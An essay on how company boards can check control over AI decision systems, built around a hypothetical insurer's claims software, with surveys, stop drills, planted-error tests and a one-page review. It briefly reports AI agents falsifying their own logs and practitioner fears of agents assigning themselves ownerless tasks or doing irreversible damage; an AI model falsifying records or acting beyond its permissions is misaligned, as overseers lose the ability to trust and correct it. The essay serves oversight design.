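Our insurer could truthfully write in its annual report that a qualified employee approves every refusal, even if one handler approved them all and spent twenty seconds on each. Investors would learn that the approval step exists, but not how many wrong refusals it stops. The company also chooses which facts to publish, and nobody outside can compare the policy with what happens in the claims department.

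### What directors report

Many surveys of boards come from firms that sell advice to them. One widely quoted figure is that 66% of directors say their boards have "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI. *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (Axios, 2026) attributes it to the consulting firm McKinsey, and *The AI reckoning* (Baig, Dave and colleagues, 2025), by McKinsey partners, quotes it. But *Governance of AI* (Marks, Abrash and Probst, 2025) had published the same figure seven months earlier, from a survey by another firm, Deloitte. Readers who see both could easily mistake one survey for two. In Deloitte's previous survey the figure was 79%, so boards seem to be learning.

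McKinsey's own interviews covered few people. The article mentions directors from 75 boards, while a footnote gives 25 directors representing about 50 boards.

Directors now spend more time on AI, but many are dissatisfied with the information they receive about it. The US National Association of Corporate Directors' *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) found that more than 62% of respondents at public companies set aside time for the full board to discuss AI. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) of about 600 directors of US public companies, 82% rated the figures linking AI's results and risks to business performance as fair or poor, or did not receive any, according to OKDiario's *El 71% de los consejeros cree que necesita más formación en IA*. In the same survey, 35% worried that relying too much on AI would weaken human judgment.

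Directors may also overestimate what they know. Boston Consulting Group surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 board members. Three-quarters of the board members considered their knowledge of AI adequate, but nearly 40% of the chief executives disagreed, according to The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI*. Chief executives are not neutral judges of this, because they have reasons to want a less assertive board. BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) adds that board members who were less confident in their knowledge more often thought their company was moving too slowly. If the insurer's directors followed this pattern, those who understood the claims system least would press hardest to extend it.

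All these figures are about knowledge, time and information. They do not show whether a company could resume making a decision it had delegated to software, or whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

Employees who manage AI risks have more specific worries. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten of these practitioners and surveyed 370 executives. The practitioners feared that agents would keep giving themselves tasks with no owner to switch them off, and that a faulty agent with permission to change data could do harm nobody could undo. One pointed out that an employee with access to medical records could build an agent and share it with a colleague, who could then see records she was not allowed to open. Nearly all the practitioners thought a company has to start with a register of its agents.

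Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells software for this purpose. Their interviews record specialists' worries and don't measure how often companies lose control of an agent.

### "Who Can Say No?"

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want companies to publish facts that others can check. They wrote mainly about AI developers but would put the same three questions to any organization that uses advanced AI in its decisions, including insurers:

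1. Who inside the organization can stop the system, and who is answerable for letting it go ahead?
2. Which outsiders check the decision, and what power do they have if they disagree?
3. What happens once AI systems build new ones faster than people can check them?

Rosenbacke and colleagues accept an answer only if it names a person, gives a date and a number that somebody else can measure, and describes a way to stop the system that people have used, or have tested under independent observation. If nobody has ever stopped the system or tested a way to do so, the organization has to say so. They set this standard because organizations often adopt a committee or policy that makes them look responsible and then carry on as before.

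An acceptable answer from the insurer might therefore be: "Since 1 March 2026, Anna Weber, head of claims, has been able to halt all refusals. Last quarter, handlers challenged 210 of the 5,000 refusals the system proposed, and she overturned 150. On 13 September, she stopped the system in a drill timed by an outside auditor." The statement "Our AI committee oversees all claims decisions" would not count as an answer.

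Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge the most informative figure. The number of stops is ambiguous, since frequent stops may reflect alert supervisors or poor work earlier on. But the 150 overturned refusals are ambiguous too, because nobody knows how many wrong refusals the handlers failed to challenge.

The question about outsiders exposes a common weakness, which is that outside evaluators can often only warn or publish and have no power to stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no AI developer that had described an outsider with that power. The insurer would have to explain what its auditor or regulator could do about a faulty claims system beyond issuing a warning.

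The question about AI building AI applies less directly to an insurer, but its supplier may also update the software faster than anyone can check it. If a new version arrived every month and a proper check of its refusals took six weeks, the insurer would never finish checking one version before the next replaced it. Rosenbacke and colleagues call unresolved findings that carry over in this way "review debt". They suggest publishing how long each system took to build and check, along with a rule on which checks must be complete before the next step.

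One proposal is to keep a register of AI agents. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date on which it stops unless someone renews it. A separate system would record what the agent did, because an agent may falsify its own log, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control to include reversing a decision, and the records they propose would include whether people could still undo it. But the insurer could supply all four facts and still have too few handlers to settle claims after the stop. The researchers support their proposal with fifty older mechanisms that they chose themselves, such as football referees and product recalls, and acknowledge that the theories they cite do not show that it would work. Three of the four researchers also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

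### Tests that leave out reversal

In *The three-year test*, published by the business school IMD, Shabad (2026) proposes a test of whether anyone still understands what the company decided. A senior leader has to explain and defend the reasoning behind an important decision from three years earlier, under hostile questioning and without preparation or documents. Shabad argues that a complete log cannot replace this understanding.

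His main example is Danske Bank, whose directors could not answer the Danish regulator's questions after its money-laundering scandal. But the regulator found that the bank had documented its decisions poorly, so better records would probably have helped. A confident speaker might pass the test with a plausible story, and an honest person with a bad memory might fail it. The test works best for the decision to delegate, because nobody at the insurer reasoned about the refusal of one particular claim, but somebody should be able to explain why the system is allowed to refuse claims at all.

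The test does not cover whether the company could resume doing the work itself. Shabad comes closer to that question when he also advises boards to treat an experienced employee's departure as a governance matter and find out what knowledge the company would lose.

In *From systems of record to systems of trust*, an article on the World Economic Forum's website, Sharma recommends a similar exercise called a "synthetic subpoena" drill, in which managers defend one high-stakes decision by an AI agent as if they were in court. If they cannot trace the decision to defined objectives and human intent, Sharma says the company should switch the system off. Sharma also wants fixed points at which a person must approve an action, a named executive who answers for it, and a search for agents that employees have built without permission. These recommendations do not include checking who would do the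 work after the system is off. The article gives Sharma's opinion, not the Forum's.

The World Economic Forum offers boards a toolkit on AI. Its module on responsibility, based on the 2015 G20/OECD principles of corporate governance, covers directors' duty to inform themselves about management's plans, the expected benefits and the legal and ethical risks. The module does not include a duty to find out whether the company could withdraw a system.

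Baig and colleagues come closer to addressing reversal. They want boards to see how often people override AI systems and the results of backup drills, and to make managers explain how much the company depends on its suppliers. They do not specify what a backup drill should include.

The international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a company to list every control and justify including it or leaving it out, as Saeri and colleagues describe. Because the standard asks for a written justification rather than a test, the insurer could describe a fallback plan that nobody has tried. ISO 22301, on business continuity, requires companies to rehearse their plans for resuming work after a disruption. This is closer to a test of reversal, but the insurer might not treat the refusal of valid claims as a disruption, because the software is still running. Its plan could also be to switch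 to other software.

### Planting errors among the files

A board can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by having someone slip flawed proposals into their queue and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports test security staff in much the same way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

At the insurer, the test might run as follows:

1. Internal auditors choose closed claims that experienced handlers agree were valid, such as a burst pipe that the customer reported late.
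2. They prepare a refusal for each claim in the form the software normally uses.
3. They mix these refusals into the ordinary queue over several weeks. The handlers know that such tests take place, but not when or in which files.
4. They block the letters, so that no real customer receives a false refusal.
5. They count how many planted refusals the handlers reject, and how many sound refusals the handlers overturn by mistake.

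The last count is necessary because a handler who rejects every refusal would catch all the planted errors.

Suppose the handlers catch 12 of 40 planted errors, or 30%. With so few files, luck plays a large part. A standard method for calculating the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the share caught, n is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

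For p = 0.3 and n = 40, the interval runs from 18% to 45%. If the software proposes 2,000 wrong refusals a year and the planted errors resemble them, the handlers probably miss between 1,100 and 1,640. This estimate is rough, but the insurer can rule out that the handlers catch most of the mistakes.

A small test is less useful for measuring improvement. If the handlers caught 18 of 40 errors after some training, their rate would have risen from 30% to 45%, but chance could easily explain the difference. With 400 planted errors, a result of 30% would have an interval of 26% to 35%. Spread over a year, 400 files would add 2% to the 20,000 refusals that handlers review. A perfect score on 40 files would not prove that handlers catch every error, because handlers who miss 7% of errors would still catch all 40 about one time in twenty.

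The overall rate also depends on which errors the auditors plant. Beck's participants caught wrong digits far more often than errors that required them to understand the rules. If 20 of the insurer's 40 files contained a wrong date and the other 20 contained a misreading of the policy, the 12 catches might be ten wrong dates and two misreadings. The board should therefore see the result for each type of error.

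The interval also assumes that each file is a separate trial. If one handler reviewed all 40, the result would measure that handler's performance better than the department's. Planted errors may make reviewers more alert than usual, so the insurer should plant them rarely and independently recheck a sample of real refusals.

### A one-page review of the claims system

The insurer's board could combine these checks on one page, which internal auditors fill in and the head of claims may comment on. The figures below are invented, on the assumption that the insurer has kept ten handlers.

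| Item | Latest evidence | Board's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Anna Weber, head of claims, since 1 March 2026; a named deputy covers nights and weekends | Someone who can stop the system is on call at all times: met |
| Limits of authority | The software pays claims of up to €5,000 alone; a handler decides larger claims and approves every refusal | No exceptions in a sample of 200 files: met |
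| Last stop drill | Sunday 13 September 2026: payments stopped in 25 minutes, but a separate mailing system sent refusal letters for three more hours | Everything stops within one hour: not met |
| Fallback capacity | Without the software, ten handlers settle 12 claims a day each; after 20 working days, the backlog would be 13,600 claims | Backlog of no more than 5,000: not met |
| Catch rate | Handlers caught 12 of 40 planted errors (30%; interval 18–45%) and overturned 3 of 60 sound refusals | At least 80% caught: not met |
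| Supplier exit | Staff rebuilt 46 of 50 files from the insurer's own copies and took over bicycle claims in nine weeks; nobody has tried the other products | Full exit within six months: not shown |
| Trigger for re-approval | The system's authority ends on 31 January 2027 unless the board renews it, or earlier if its powers grow, its model changes or a handler leaves | The board votes before the authority continues |

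A director who has never studied machine learning can see from this page that the approval of refusals is not working. The insurer's software proposes about 80 refusals a day, or eight for each of the ten handlers, so lack of time is probably not the main cause. The board could require handlers to decide these claims from the original files before they see the software's answer. The handlers have time for this, and the software could keep paying small claims.

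The backlog is a harder problem. Keeping it within the limit of 5,000 claims would mean settling 550 a day, which takes 46 handlers at 12 claims each. That is 36 more than would remain, and hiring them would cost about €2.2 million a year. The board might reasonably decide that this is too expensive and accept a larger backlog, but the directors would have to vote for the higher limit and record their reasons in the minutes.

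The page leaves out some parts of a full reversibility test, such as lasting harm to customers and pressure from competitors. It also covers only one system, and a large company may have thousands of agents. The board can use a register of all its agents to choose the few whose mistakes would do the most damage, and request the page only for those.

### Objections

Many boards may lack the expertise to use such a review. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 83% of S&P 500 boards had named AI a material risk, but only 2.7% of their directors had disclosed expertise in it (Business Chief, 2026). New appointments may be slow to change this. In PwC's survey, 81% of directors considered fit with the board's culture very important in their next candidate, while 27% said the same of specialized expertise.

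The one-page review reduces the problem, since directors can ask why letters went out for three hours after the stop without understanding how the model works. But they need to notice when the test itself is poor, for instance when all 40 planted errors have obviously wrong dates. An auditor who reports directly to the board could help. One director with AI expertise would also be useful, unless the others stop asking questions and leave the subject to her.

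Managers may also manipulate the numbers. They could plant easy errors, warn the handlers, or hold the stop drill on a quiet morning with the best engineer on duty. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect people to game any measure as soon as it matters, as surgeons do when they keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. They suggest that an independent supervisor keep the raw logs, audit a sample and publish every change in the counting rules. The insurer should also take its planted errors from real complaints and pay nobody a bonus for the catch rate. These steps make manipulation harder, but an auditor who depends on managers for promotion may still be lenient.

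Naming one person could also make her a scapegoat. If the board had cut the staff and chosen the supplier, blaming Weber for wrong refusals would put her in Elish's moral crumple zone. Rosenbacke and colleagues want to identify the person who made a decision and keep a record of everyone who supplied evidence or objected. They would judge that person on whether she disclosed the evidence and answered warnings, not on whether the result was good. They concede that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend.

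For the insurer, this means Weber should be responsible only for what she can control. She needs the power to stop the system without asking the operations manager. The page should record any request for staff that the board refused, and the directors who approved the limits should also sign it. Then, if Weber asks for five more handlers and the board refuses, the directors will find it harder to blame her for the backlog.

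### Evidence that reviews prevent failures

None of the proposals above includes data on whether companies that carry out such reviews have fewer failures. Baig and colleagues cite an MIT study in which companies whose boards understood digital technology and AI had a return on equity 10.9 percentage points higher than that of their peers. But profit is a poor measure of control, because an insurer can increase it by refusing valid claims. Successful companies may also find it easier to recruit directors with this knowledge.

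A survey of more than 2,100 senior leaders by the accounting firm KPMG has a similar weakness, because it relied on companies' descriptions of themselves and nobody tested whether their governance worked. Only 11% of organizations said they were getting measurable results from AI at scale, and over 80% of those reported having the governance to manage its risks, according to A&O Shearman's *The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026).

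There is better evidence on compulsory disclosure from emissions reporting. Saeri and colleagues cite research on British listed companies, which cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government required them to report their emissions. Public reporting can therefore change what companies do. But catch rates are harder to compare across companies than tonnes of carbon dioxide, because they depend on how hard the planted errors are to spot.

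Regular reports to the board don't always prevent failures either. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing set up a board committee that received regular safety reports, but a door plug still blew off one of its aircraft in 2024. A regulator could test the one-page review by asking forty insurers to adopt it and choosing half of them at random to start a year early. Independent handlers would then recheck a sample of refusals from all forty and count how many were wrong.
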